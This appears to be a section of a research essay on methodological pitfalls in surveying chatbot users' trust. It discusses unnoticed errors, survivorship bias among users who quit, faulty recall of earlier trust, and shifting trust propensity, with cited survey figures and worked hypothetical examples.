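Wary people can come to trust a chatbot without deliberately testing it. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes interviews with people who had used a chatbot for voting advice. Most of them trusted it to some extent, including people with a negative attitude towards AI. None could recall a specific false or biased answer. One interviewee who disliked AI and had never used a language model before trusted the chatbot because it appeared competent.

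### Errors that users never notice

Many people know that chatbots make mistakes but don't recognise the ones they receive. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 and found that 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Among those who answered a question about checking its output, about 75% said they checked at least some of the time. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% said they always checked, 51% said it depended on the situation, and 11% said they never did. Some participants who said they always checked also admitted relying on the chatbot's summaries without question, so these figures probably overstate how much people check.

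Elangovan and colleagues could see possible errors that users might otherwise have missed. During the week of hidden warnings, their checking model flagged 43% of the chatbots' answers, nearly all for minor concerns, most commonly possible hallucinations. One participant later realised that chatbots "may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought". The checking model also makes mistakes. In a test on 100 conversations, it agreed with the researchers only 75% of the time about whether there was a problem, although an independent human judge did no better.

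If trusting users notice fewer errors, surveys can show buffering where there is none. Suppose a chatbot gives a trusting user and a wary user six false references each in a month, and each one they notice lowers their trust by half a point. The trusting user notices two and loses 1 point, while the wary user notices four and loses 2. The trusting user appears more forgiving, even though both react identically to each error they see. This is a realistic concern because Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people with higher initial ratings flagged fewer problems, although the complacency experiment that Lee and See describe found the opposite.

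### Users who have left

Surveys of current users leave out people who stopped using a chatbot after a bad error. This can make high initial trust appear to amplify the loss of trust when it doesn't. Suppose trusting users start at 8 out of 10 and wary users at 5. A serious error lowers trust by 4 points in half of each group and doesn't affect the rest, and anyone whose trust falls below 3 stops using the chatbot. Both groups lose an average of 2 points, but a survey of the remaining users would show a drop from 8 to 6 among trusting users and no drop among wary users, because the wary users who lost trust have left.

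| | Trusting users | Wary users |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop, everyone | 2 | 2 |
| Trust of those who lost 4 points | 4 | 1 |
| Who remains | Everyone | Only those who lost nothing |
| Average drop, remaining users | 2 | 0 |

A survey of the remaining users would suggest that only trusting people lose trust after an error, because the wary people who reacted just as strongly have stopped using the chatbot.

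Surveys show signs of this kind of selection, though they can't show how often an error caused it. Kelley and colleagues found the least trust among people who didn't use generative AI. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, a survey of 115 UK students, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, and they describe frequent use as increasing trust. But students who trust it more have a reason to use it more often, and those it disappointed may have cut back.

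Recruitment can narrow the sample further. In Elangovan and colleagues' study, 134 people met the requirements and 45 completed both weeks. The requirements included using chatbots for an hour a day and letting researchers read the conversations, which few wary people would accept.

### Remembering earlier trust

When users are asked whether an error changed their trust in a chatbot, they usually have to recall how much they trusted it before, and their current opinion can influence that memory. Someone whose trust fell from 8 to 5 out of 10 but who remembers starting at 6 will report a small fall. People may also mean different things by a "large" fall. A user who once trusted every answer might call a drop from 9 to 7 large, while a more sceptical user might call it small.

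Researchers can check people's memories of how their trust changed by collecting ratings over time. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), participants rated their trust in GitHub Copilot, a program that suggests code, before a lecture, after it and after a later project. The second and third surveys also asked whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Comparing these answers with the ratings can show how well people remember changes over a short period. People probably find it harder to remember when an error happened if it was several years ago.

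### When use changes the propensity

Trust propensity partly reflects a person's history with technology, so years of good experience with ChatGPT could raise both their propensity score and their trust in ChatGPT. In Karg and colleagues' model, propensity influences trust, but a survey taken at a single time can't rule out that trust also influences propensity.

Public attitudes to AI can shift. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two survey waves, from before and after generative AI became popular. Average acceptance fell in five of seven scenarios, which included decisions about hiring and prisoner release. Across all the scenarios, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. Acceptance of AI in specific scenarios is different from trust propensity, and many things besides chatbot errors could have lowered it. Still, researchers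 who measure general attitudes after years of public experience with AI can't assume that people started with those attitudes.

A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, could avoid several of these problems. No published panel from 2026 or earlier seems to have measured people's trust propensity before a widely reported AI failure and then followed them through it. Such a panel would need to keep questioning people who stopped using the chatbot, and ask everyone whether they had heard about the failure or experienced it themselves. Even then, people who follow AI news would be more likely to hear about the failure, and might differ in trust propensity from those who don't. Users of a similar chatbot that had not failed could serve as a comparison group, but only if the news didn't lower their trust in chatbots generally.
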